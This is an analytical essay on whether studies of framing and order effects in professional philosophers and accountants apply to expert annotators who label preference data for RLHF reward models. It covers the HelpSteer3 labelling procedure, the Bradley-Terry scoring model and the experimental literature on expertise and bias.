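# Whether expertise findings from short-case intuition studies carry over to reward-model annotation

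## What reward-model annotators do and what framing studies test

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses. Developers train it on preference labels. Each label records which of two responses a paid annotator judged better. Developers then use the model's scores to train the AI system further or to choose among its outputs. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

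Many annotators now have professional qualifications. AI firms contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade model answers (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*). Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour to train AI models, including cooks and osteopaths as well as lawyers (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026). Developers want experts partly for their knowledge, since a cardiologist can catch a wrong dose, and partly because they hope experts will label more consistently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA and attributes the high agreement among its annotators partly to strict recruitment.

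Research on judgment gives a reason to doubt that experts are less swayed by wording than other people. For more than forty years psychologists, and later philosophers, have given groups of people vignettes (short written hypothetical cases, each with a question), varied only the wording or the order, and found that the answers shift. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* that professional philosophers' answers shift about as much as those of other academics. If that finding carries over to annotation, a developer who hires experts gets their knowledge but no protection against a badly worded instruction. It might also carry over in direction but not in size, or not at all, because annotators do a rather different job from people who answer vignettes.

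High agreement among annotators does not show that the wording of their guidelines had no effect. The annotators in each part of the NVIDIA project worked from the same guidelines, so a phrase that nudged all of them toward longer answers would not have lowered their agreement. It is also unclear how much of the agreement came from recruitment. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.894 on the science prompts, where annotators needed a relevant degree, and 0.896 on the general prompts, where they did not. This is a weak comparison because the prompts differed, and the team had already dropped outlying labels from both sets.

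### From a prompt to a label

Each task in the NVIDIA project starts with a prompt that a real user sent to a chatbot, often with several earlier turns of conversation. Two models from a pool of 17 each write a response. The annotator sees both responses and checks whether the item belongs in the project. The guidelines exclude prompts that contain personal data, ask for unsafe content or need facts from after July 2024. They also exclude requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset leaves out many questions on which a doctor or lawyer would have most to add.

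If the item passes, the annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and writes 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score. The annotator then compares the two responses by picking a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), excluding zero, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. A separate option covers pairs in which neither response is valid. Annotators may use a search engine but no AI tools.

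Annotators choose using a rubric, a written list of criteria that puts overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. The guidelines illustrate correctness with the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. Response 2 gets the date and city right but names England. Response 1 ranks higher because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

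Annotators have some discretion over how strong a preference to record. The guidelines tie the strength to the difference between the two helpfulness scores: 0 to 1 point means "slightly better", 1 to 2 points "better", and 2 or more "much better". If an annotator gives the Spain answer a 3 and the England answer a 1, the difference of 2 fits both "better" and "much better", so the guidelines allow either −2 or −3.

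Three to five people label each pair independently. The team keeps the three labels that agree most, discards the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and otherwise rounds their average. Given labels of −3, −2, −2 and 1, the team would drop the 1 and round the average of the other three, −2.33, to −2. Pairs that round to 0 stay in the published dataset, but the team doesn't train the reward model on them.

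### From labels to scores

Developers often simplify the label further before training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how early projects collected graded preferences and then kept only the winner. The usual link between winners and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

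Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to responses A and B, and P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training works backwards from the labels to the scores. For each label, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty. If 73 in 100 labels on pairs like this one favour A, the difference between the two scores settles near 1.

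The formula has no term for the wording of the instructions or for which response came first, so anything that changes annotators' choices can change the scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call a preference label "a situated record of comparative judgment". In their analysis, influences that push annotators in different directions tend to fade as labels accumulate, but an influence that pushes most annotators the same way does not, because collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted proportion of choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and use framing and order effects to question whether some labels record real preferences.

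### Framing effects and order effects

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts, or the same task, in different words. The standard example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes.

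One group of 152 participants read the "saved" version, in which 200 people would be saved under one programme, while the other offered a one-third chance that all 600 would be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody would. In this group, 72 percent chose the sure option over the gamble. Another group of 155 read the "die" version, in which 400 people would die under one programme, while the other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the sure option.

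If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two versions describe the same pair of programmes. Changing the wording moved the share who gambled by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by arguing that each further life saved or lost matters a little less to people than the one before, and that the wording determines whether they think about the gain or the loss. When people think about lives saved, saving 200 for certain seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. When they think about deaths, 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. Each respondent saw only one version, so the effect is a difference between groups, and nobody had to contradict themselves to produce it.

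The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the two versions may not state the same facts, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If they do, it makes sense to prefer the sure thing in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then affect choices just as much when a version comes second, after a similar problem in the opposite wording. In their data the effect was smaller. This answer is only partly convincing, since people may adjust their second reply to fit their first, whatever they take the words to mean.

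An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the order in which a person sees the items. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested for order effects with versions of the trolley problem, in which one person is killed to save five. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Respondents rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

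Across all respondents, the same Switch case received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or a close variant of Push. The Push rating hardly changed with order. People who have just condemned the pushing seem to carry some of that verdict over to the switch, while little seems to carry over the other way. Respondents were also more likely to give the two cases the same rating when Push came first (45 percent) than when Switch did (24 percent).

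Both effects have counterparts in annotation. A developer can ask annotators which response is more helpful or which is less helpful, and two responses can present the same survival figures, one as lives saved and the other as deaths. An annotator also reads one response before the other and judges each pair after many earlier pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that reward modelling treats successive labels as independent, although an annotator's preferences may drift over a long series. The comparison is limited because two responses usually differ in substance as well as wording, and an annotator who prefers the one with better facts shows no framing effect.

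### Three kinds of expertise

Philosophers use cases like Switch and Push as evidence. A moral theory that approves of pushing the hiker is less credible if pushing him seems clearly wrong, but that judgment is poor evidence if it depends on which case came first. The expertise defence is the claim that philosophers' training makes their judgments about cases more reliable than those of untrained people, so inconsistent answers from students need not cast doubt on philosophers' judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman name Kirk Ludwig, Thomas Grundmann and Timothy Williamson as holding optimistic views of this sort.

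A developer who hires a chemist to label chemistry answers also assumes that training improves judgment, but the training differs from a philosopher's. Philosophers are trained in judging cases, with long practice at working out which features of a hypothetical situation matter and whether two verdicts are consistent. Domain experts know the subject of the response. Wang and colleagues selected for this knowledge when they required work experience in software engineering for the code prompts. Practiced annotators have a third kind of expertise, skill at annotation itself, which includes knowing the rubric and how it ranks one fault against another. For HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, annotators had to complete a training course and pass trial assignments before they could join.

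The football example shows how much these kinds of expertise can differ. Subject knowledge, or a quick search, establishes that Spain won. Practice at annotation teaches annotators that one mistake about the main question outweighs two about details. Training in moral philosophy adds almost nothing here, but it might help a good deal more than a chemistry degree if the prompt came from someone wondering whether to report a friend for cheating.

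Practice at annotation may also affect the labels. In the NVIDIA dataset, the general, science and code labels cluster around one response being "better" than the other, while the multilingual labels cluster around no difference. The vendor Scale AI managed the annotators for the first three groups, and another vendor, Translated, managed those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, but they add that easier multilingual prompts could also explain the pattern. If the training is responsible, it affected the labels of both science graduates and generalists.

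Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study bears most directly on training in judging cases. Applying it to a chemist who compares two long answers means extending it to a different kind of expertise and a different task. The tasks differ in several ways. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and annotators also work for money. The disease problem has fewer than a hundred words, while an average item in the NVIDIA dataset, with its conversation and both responses, has about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words.

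| Difference | Vignette studies | Reward-model annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | One short case, then a choice or a rating | Two long responses side by side, often after a conversation |
| Time | Usually under two minutes, at the respondent's own pace | Longer tasks, often under deadlines |
| Pay | Often volunteers or students in a classroom | Paid contractors, often working through a vendor |
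| Written guidance | The question, sometimes with a short instruction | Detailed guidelines with a rubric and worked examples |

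## Framing and order effects in professional philosophers

Around 2010, nearly all experiments on judgments about philosophical cases had used people without training in philosophy, mostly American undergraduates. Horvath (2022) explains in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* that this made the expertise defence attractive, because an advocate could accept every result and still deny that it applied to professionals. But the defence also implies that philosophers would respond differently, which researchers could test by giving them the same cases.

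In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested order effects in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found effects of about the same size in all three. Some of the cases were trolley problems. Others concerned moral luck, as when two people drive drunk in the same way and only one kills somebody. The rest contrasted doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person versus failing to offer your own.

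Kauppinen reports in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, a defence of philosophers' use of such cases, that 54 percent of philosophers rated turning the trolley and pushing the man as equally bad when they saw the switch case first, compared with 73 percent when they saw the pushing case first. Order also seemed to affect which general principles philosophers accepted. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about the doctrine of the double effect, here the view that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Of those who had seen the switch case first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of the others, although by then everyone had judged the same cases.

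### The 2015 study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their second study to give expertise the best chance of making a difference, using famous cases that most philosophers would recognise and keeping the wording close to the originals. They recruited by email from philosophy and other departments in the United States, excluding departments they had contacted before. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 94 percent had PhDs, as did 87 percent of the others, so the comparison is about training in philosophy rather than education in general.

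Each respondent judged two trolley cases and then two risky choices modelled on the disease problem. One concerned a disease that threatened 800 people, with a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-quarter chance of saving everyone. The other concerned a nuclear meltdown, with 600 lives at stake and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Respondents read one problem in the "saved" wording and the other in the "die" wording, in random order. To measure the framing effect, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used only the problem that each person saw first. These are the shares who chose the gamble:

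| Group | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The wording moved the philosophers slightly more than the other academics, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.41). The study was large enough to detect a big protective effect of training, but not a very small one. Because respondents got their wording at random, the 47-point shift among philosophers means that probably at least 47 in every 100 of them would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

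Order also affected the risky choices. People gambled more often on a "saved" problem right after a "die" problem, and less often on a "die" problem right after a "saved" one. In both wordings, the second answers were closer to an even split, and the shift was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a trolley variant called Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Respondents gave Drop and Switch the same rating 46 percent of the time when Switch came first and 70 percent of the time when Drop came first. The result closest to supporting the expertise defence was that philosophers showed a slightly smaller order effect than the other academics across the trolley pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

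The 2012 result about general principles did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect at almost the same rate whether they saw Switch first (59 percent) or second (62 percent). Kauppinen finds this somewhat encouraging because it suggests that philosophers don't simply base their principles on whichever case they saw first.

Philosophers' answers about another principle did shift, however. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether helping several people by harming one is better, worse or the same if the harm is personal and face to face. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32 percent answered "better", compared with 22 percent of those who had seen Push. The other academics showed no detectable shift. If a developer asks an expert to turn a few example pairs into a general rule for a rubric, the rule may similarly depend on which examples the expert saw.

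### Familiarity, stable opinions and claimed expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked respondents about their background, because a doctorate in philosophy doesn't make someone a specialist in trolley problems. Of the philosophers, 77 percent already knew both trolley problems and the doctrine of the double effect, 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion on them before the study, and 20 percent claimed expertise. Fewer knew of framing effects (62 percent), had a stable opinion on them (26 percent) or claimed expertise in them (13 percent).

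None of these subgroups showed reliably smaller effects than the remaining philosophers. Philosophers who called themselves experts on framing effects still showed them. Half of all respondents had an enforced delay for reflection, which also made no difference.

Professors who specialised in ethics rated the two trolley cases the same 26 percent of the time when Switch came first and 56 percent of the time when it came second, a shift of 30 points. Among all other philosophers the shift was 10 points, from 42 to 52 percent. This is only weak evidence that specialising in ethics makes order effects worse. The analysis included only 99 specialists, the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and it was one of eleven comparisons between subgroups, enough that one or two would be likely to look striking by luck. It is safer to conclude that specialists showed no sign of being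 much less affected by order.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising. They still doubted that the best-known authors on the subject, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, would change their verdicts if the cases were reordered. They claim only that they looked for a level of expertise that protects people from order effects and didn't find one.

### Judging yourself and judging someone else

*Moral intuitions* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) examines a different framing effect, the actor-observer bias, in which people sometimes judge an act differently when the story is about "you" than when it is about someone else. Few moral theories allow that difference, since an act that is permissible for you should be permissible for anyone in the same position.

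Tobia and colleagues took their first story from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if a foreign visitor kills the other one. The visitor is "you" in one version and a man called Jim in the other. The researchers asked 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers whether the visitor was morally obliged to shoot. In a second experiment, they asked 49 philosophers whether it was permissible for "you", or for a man called John, to turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. They compared these answers with those Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz had already collected from undergraduates. The table gives the share who answered yes.

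| Question | Group | "You" | Jim or John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliged to shoot one prisoner? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to turn the trolley? | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Both groups responded to the change of person, but in opposite directions. If this pattern were general, mixing expert and non-expert annotators would partly cancel out their biases, while using only experts would replace the non-experts' bias with the opposite one.

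It probably isn't general. One problem is that the change of person might be relevant. Kauppinen cites the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton, who points out that philosophers know morally relevant things about themselves that they don't know about a thinly described stranger. Tobia and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and replied that a defender would need to show both that philosophers believe they have, say, better motives than Jim, and that the belief is true.

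More seriously, the effect may not exist. The samples were small, and Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found no significant effect in philosophers or laypeople when they later tested an actor-observer scenario with much more statistical power. Horvath now regards the original result as disconfirmed, though he isn't a neutral judge because he co-authored the failed replication.

Horvath is equally doubtful about a companion experiment, in which the smell of a disinfectant appeared to alter philosophers' moral judgments. That was a priming effect, in which a cue before the task is supposed to influence the answer. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe 2025) argues that researchers used to group priming with framing as evidence that almost anything could sway judgments, but that framing effects have since held up and priming effects have not. Doubts about the disinfectant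 experiment therefore give little reason to doubt the framing effect in the disease problem.

### Five framings in one experiment

The actor-observer scenario was one of five in the same experiment, which Horvath and Wiegmann describe in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested laypeople and philosophers who had at least a master's degree and worked on moral philosophy. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data. Each participant read all five scenarios, with framings meant either to raise or to lower agreement with a moral claim.

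One scenario, Prospect, was a version of the disease problem. Another, Focus, concerned Carl, who sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. He can divert it with loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated their agreement with the claim that Carl should make the noises. For half of them, the claim ended by saying that the five would be saved. For the other half, it ended by saying that the fisherman would be killed. The remaining two scenarios tested mental accounting, in which people weigh the same cost differently depending on what they group it with, and the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive.

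Framing shifted the judgments of both philosophers and laypeople when the five scenarios were analyzed together. The shift was larger in laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When the scenarios were analyzed separately, only Prospect had a clear effect on philosophers, while both Prospect and Focus did on laypeople. Under a more lenient statistical test, philosophers showed an effect in three scenarios and laypeople in four.

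These counts are a poor guide to how much the groups differ, because an effect can fall just inside the threshold in one group and just outside it in the other. Comparing effect sizes directly is better, and on that comparison philosophers did better in Focus and Prospect. When a reader asked whether these results would survive a correction for testing several scenarios, Wiegmann replied that the Prospect result would but the Focus result would not.

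The best evidence that philosophers resist framing is Horvath and Wiegmann's result on the disease problem, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found philosophers no better than other academics on that problem. Chance or small differences in wording could explain the conflict. So could the comparison groups, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman's consisted almost entirely of people with PhDs and Horvath and Wiegmann's consisted of laypeople. If a long education of any kind makes people a little harder to sway, philosophers would resist framing better than laypeople but no better than other academics. Neither study can settle whether it does, but the possibility matters for annotation. If chemists with PhDs turned out to be steadier than ordinary crowdworkers, a developer couldn't tell from that alone whether knowing chemistry had helped.

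Horvath and Wiegmann don't think their result rescues the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted without experiments which framings philosophers would resist. A philosopher who relies on a judgment about a new case therefore can't know in advance whether it is one that framing would affect. Horvath and Wiegmann do allow for a more modest defence, built up from experiments one factor at a time.

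In at least one case, training gave no visible protection. The same two researchers, with Karina Meyer, asked ethicists about pushing one person in front of a train to save nine. According to Kauppinen, 32 percent of the ethicists accepted the push when they saw this choice first, and 55 percent accepted it after judging a longer version with four extra options. Horvath notes that this shift was highly significant among ethicists but not significant among laypeople. Kauppinen replies that nobody can weigh six options at once by intuition. One of the extra options was to drop two people through a trapdoor, which made pushing one person look good by comparison. Ethicists normally avoid this problem by comparing cases two at a time, as annotators do with responses.

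### Whether "200 saved" means "at least 200"

David Mandel's "at least" reading of the disease problem is especially important when the respondents are experts, because it could mean that the philosophers' 47-point shift was not a failure of expertise. The problem states both possible outcomes of the gamble, but for the sure option it gives only the number saved or only the number who die. Philosophers who read that number as a minimum were answering two questions that differed in meaning, and their answers to both may have been sensible.

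Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who know the framing literature presumably know that the numbers in the problem are meant to be exact, so they should have shown a smaller effect, and they didn't. This argument is stronger than their argument from second answers because it doesn't depend on how people adjust one answer to fit another. It does assume that the experts applied what they knew while filling in a questionnaire. Without the enforced delay, the median respondent took 45 seconds over the first risky choice.

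Mandel's reading can't explain the trolley results, since Switch and Push contain no number that a reader could take as a minimum. It also doesn't apply to the shark scenario, where readers are told explicitly that the five will live and the fisherman will die. The two wordings of that scenario differ only in emphasis, and philosophers showed no significant framing effect on it. This roughly fits the idea that a difference in meaning caused part of the philosophers' shift on the disease problem and that they were otherwise fairly resistant to changes of emphasis. One scenario is weak evidence for that idea, but it is a reason not to treat 47 points as an estimate of how far a change of emphasis alone in a rubric would move an expert annotator.

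### Whether philosophers could use their skill

The philosopher Regina Rini found the 2012 results puzzling because someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember what they think about it, and the order of a questionnaire can't change what they decided long ago. Philosophers whose answers changed with the order may therefore never have settled on a view, or may waver in the view they have. Rini argued that neither would do much harm to philosophy, as long as those philosophers don't present their judgments about such cases as reliable.

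Schwitzgebel answered Rini and other critics in 2015. He pointed out that philosophers in the second study had been asked directly whether their opinions were stable, and that those who said yes had shown order effects just as large. He inferred that philosophers are poor judges of their own stability. Rini replied that professionals may not like to admit to unstable opinions, so the question might not have identified the philosophers whose opinions were stable. This has some merit, but the reluctance can't have been overwhelming. Only philosophers who knew both trolley problems and the doctrine of the double effect got the question, and only about half of them claimed a stable opinion.

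Two other critics, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, suggested that people might learn something from the first case and reasonably apply it to the second. Schwitzgebel thought specialists were unlikely to learn anything new about trolley problems from a short questionnaire. Horne and Livengood also doubted that a brief experiment would have a lasting influence on philosophers' beliefs. Schwitzgebel agreed, but said the worry was instead that an opinion might go one way on one occasion and the other way on the next. This is the relevant worry for annotation, because a preference label records one judgment on one occasion.

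Kauppinen objects that the experiments don't reflect how philosophers normally consider cases. Philosophers usually use a case to test a particular idea, for example that it is always wrong to do harm even to prevent greater harm. They keep similar cases in mind, give less weight to verdicts they feel unsure of, and then face colleagues who are eager to find a mistake. A questionnaire removes all of this, and the answers have no consequences. Kauppinen admits to being inclined to finish such surveys as fast as possible. Another objection is that Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how bad each act was, while the philosophical dispute is about whether it is permissible, and two impermissible acts can differ in how bad they are.

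Kauppinen also offers an explanation of the trolley results that is more charitable to philosophers. Both cases contain a reason to save more people and a reason not to harm anyone against their will. People who see the pushing case first have the reason not to harm fresh in their minds, so they give it more weight when they judge the switch case. When the switch case comes first, the reason to save more people is fresh, but people reject pushing too firmly for it to make much difference. On this account, people are responding to genuine moral reasons and only misjudging their weight, and they can correct the mistake by comparing more cases side by side.

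This is plausible, and if it is right, the effects should shrink as an experiment comes closer to ordinary philosophical reflection. None of the studies above came close enough to test this. Kauppinen is not convinced that anyone can test expertise with cases except by judging other people's judgments, which makes the defence hard to refute but also gives outsiders little reason to accept it. Rini told Kauppinen in private that the philosophers best placed to think about a case often have a theory to protect. Tobia and colleagues had already argued that the burden of proof lies with the defenders, who should produce cases in which irrelevant factors sway ordinary people but not philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann's Focus scenario may be a first example.

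Even if Kauppinen's argument is right, it supports philosophical practice more than annotation. Annotators judge unrelated pairs one after another, have no theory to test, and label each pair independently of colleagues who might object. In these respects, annotation is more like answering a questionnaire than taking part in a philosophy seminar.

### The kinds of case these results cover

Horvath distinguishes two things expertise might mean. Experts might give much better answers than other people, as chess masters do, or they might just be less swayed by irrelevant details. Framing and order studies test only the second. A chemist can be far better than a layperson at spotting an impossible reaction and still change their verdict when the question is reworded.

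Most tests on philosophers used moral dilemmas. The evidence from other areas is sparse and slightly more favourable to philosophers. Guido Löhr gave philosophers and laypeople several versions of a thought experiment about whether to spend the rest of one's life in a machine that produces pleasant experiences. The philosophers were somewhat more consistent across the versions, though 29 percent of them contradicted themselves.

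Within ethics, the effects also seem to depend on how firmly people hold their verdicts, as the contrast between Switch and Push suggests. Kauppinen cites two studies of ordinary people, one using trolley problems and one using cases about knowledge, in which the judgments people felt surest of changed least. The finding that philosophers do no better than other academics is therefore best supported for short, invented dilemmas that divide opinion and have no agreed answer. The closest annotation tasks are those where two responses are almost equal in quality or the prompt asks for moral advice. None of these experiments tested whether wording or order can outweigh a strong, checkable reason to prefer one response, such as the other naming the wrong winner of a football tournament.

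## Tests in other professions and reasons expertise might protect

People in many professions find out whether their judgments were correct, but philosophers seldom do when they judge hypothetical cases. According to one influential account of expertise, this feedback is the main reason experience improves judgment in some jobs and not in others. If the account also covers framing effects, philosophers are a poor guide to how a chemist or an accountant would respond to a change of wording.

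### Feedback and skill

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that experts' competence depends partly on the task. Psychologists who studied decisions had kept finding biased professionals, while cognitive scientists had found experts better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau argued that both pictures were correct but incomplete. Livestock judges, grain inspectors, chess masters and accountants had shown skill, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts had performed poorly.

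Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying intuition, Kahneman its errors and Klein its successes in firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock traders get plenty of practice but have little to learn from it, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

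People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients. This gave the patients typhoid, and each new case seemed to confirm the physician's skill.

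Professionals may also be skilled at only part of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Shanteau listed auditors, physicians and nurses both among the professions where experts perform well and among those where they perform poorly. Auditors, for example, may judge hard data such as unpaid invoices well but do much worse with softer evidence such as signs of fraud.

In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (2010), Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues applied this research to the expertise defence. In fields that reliably produce experts, such as weather forecasting and livestock judging, trainees see a vast number of cases and quickly learn the right answer to each. Weinberg and colleagues found nothing comparable in a philosopher's training. They concluded that supporters of the defence had no good reason to assume that training protects philosophers from the mistakes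 undergraduates make. Steve Clarke later went further and argued that philosophers are very unlikely to have developed accurate intuitions.

Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, gives three replies. Most of the research concerns predicting events, choosing interventions or sorting items into fixed categories, and philosophers who disagree about what knowledge is aren't doing any of these. Researchers also often compare professionals with a statistical formula, and a clinician can do worse than the formula but still better than a novice. Finally, people become skilled at some tasks without much direct feedback. These replies are reasonable for philosophers, but the first applies poorly to annotators, because picking a number from −3 to 3 under written definitions is quite close to sorting items into fixed categories.

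Bach also distinguishes the accuracy of experts' judgments from their stability, using chess as an example. Chess masters understand chess better than beginners do, but an unrelated earlier problem can lead them to abandon the correct solution to the current one. Few activities offer better feedback than chess, so good feedback evidently doesn't always protect experts from order effects.

Another reason to doubt that ordinary feedback would remove framing effects is that learning the outcome can correct a poor recommendation without revealing that the wording influenced it. A doctor who recommends surgery after reading survival rates may learn how the operation went, but won't learn what they would have recommended after reading death rates.

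### Why experts might keep their framing effects

Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed in the 1990s, gives a reason to expect framing effects in experts. According to the theory, people store the same information in several forms at once, including a verbatim representation of the exact words and numbers and a simpler gist representation of their meaning. In *A new intuitionism*, Reyna (2012) describes an advanced kind of intuition that relies on gist, and precise analysis that relies on verbatim detail.

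Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, work through the disease problem with one verbatim representation and two levels of gist:

| Representation | "Saved" wording: sure option or gamble | "Die" wording: sure option or gamble | Which option it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 200 saved, or 1/3 × 600 = 200 saved on average | 400 die, or 2/3 × 600 = 400 die on average | Neither |
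| More or less | Fewer saved with a higher chance, or more saved with a lower chance | Fewer die with a higher chance, or more die with a lower chance | Neither |
| Some or none | Some saved, or either some or none saved | Some die, or either some or none die | The sure option for "saved", the gamble for "die" |

The sure option and the gamble tie when compared by exact numbers or by more versus less, but not when compared by some versus none. In the "saved" version, the sure option looks better because saving some people is better than perhaps saving none. In the "die" version, the gamble looks better because only it offers a chance that nobody dies.

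Researchers can test this explanation by deleting the mention of a two-thirds chance of saving nobody from the gamble in the "saved" version. The arithmetic stays the same, because saving nobody adds zero to the expected total. Tversky and Kahneman's account, in which each further life matters a little less than the one before, therefore predicts no change. But the deletion removes the contrast between saving some people and saving none, and people often become indifferent between the options. This is good evidence that the contrast contributes to the framing effect.

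The theory applies to experts because people are thought to rely on simpler gist as they gain experience in a field. The main example in *Expert Decision making*, by Helm, McCormick and Reyna, is the treatment of chest pain. Cardiologists diagnose it more accurately than general physicians, but they use fewer pieces of information and make cruder decisions, mostly sending patients either home or to intensive care. The same habit should make experts more responsive to the contrast between some and none, so Helm and colleagues predict that experts in their own field will show larger framing effects than novices.

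This prediction doesn't cover every change of wording. Helm and colleagues also describe a test in which experienced emergency medical technicians didn't follow their guidelines literally when a patient didn't fit them, and chose better care as a result. If expert annotators treat a rubric the same way, replacing a phrase with a close synonym should affect them less than it affects novices. Changing a question of degree into a question of some or none could affect them more, such as asking whether a response contains any errors instead of how accurate it is.

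### Accountants

Certified public accountants seem well placed to resist framing effects. They work with numbers, learn about expected value during their training and must take 80 hours of further education every two years. Reyna and colleagues tested 259 of them, with an average of 11 years' experience, alongside 648 college students. Each participant answered one disease problem and one business problem. One of the two described gains, such as lives saved, and the other described losses. These are the shares who chose the gamble, with the disease and business problems combined:

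| Group | Gains | Losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29.6% | 64.5% | 34.9 points |
| Accountants | 42.4% | 78.3% | 35.9 points |

The accountants gambled more often than the students under both wordings, but the wording shifted the two groups by almost the same amount (p = 0.849). The expertise gap (the framing effect in non-experts minus the framing effect in experts) was −1 point. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from about −10 to +8 points, so the study rules out strong protection against framing but not modest protection.

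About half of the accountants chose the same kind of option both times. Of those who switched, 113 took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, as the framing effect predicts, while 20 did the reverse. Random carelessness would have produced roughly equal numbers of each.

Reyna and colleagues told participants that all the numbers were exact, so "$10 for sure" couldn't mean $9 or $11. This also ruled out reading "200 saved" as "at least 200", as David Mandel suggests people do. Some participants may have skimmed the instruction or failed to apply an example about dollars to lives, but it is hard to attribute a 36-point shift among accountants entirely to a misreading they had just been warned against.

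The business problem tested whether accountants do better on problems from their own field. Both groups showed slightly smaller framing effects on the business problem than on the disease problem, and the reduction was no larger for accountants (p = 0.874). Matching the subject to the profession therefore gave no detectable protection, but it didn't make the accountants worse either, as Helm and colleagues' prediction implies it should have. Reyna and colleagues regard the results as support for fuzzy-trace theory. The results do support the theory's claim that framing effects persist despite expertise, but they count against the bolder claim that expertise enlarges them.

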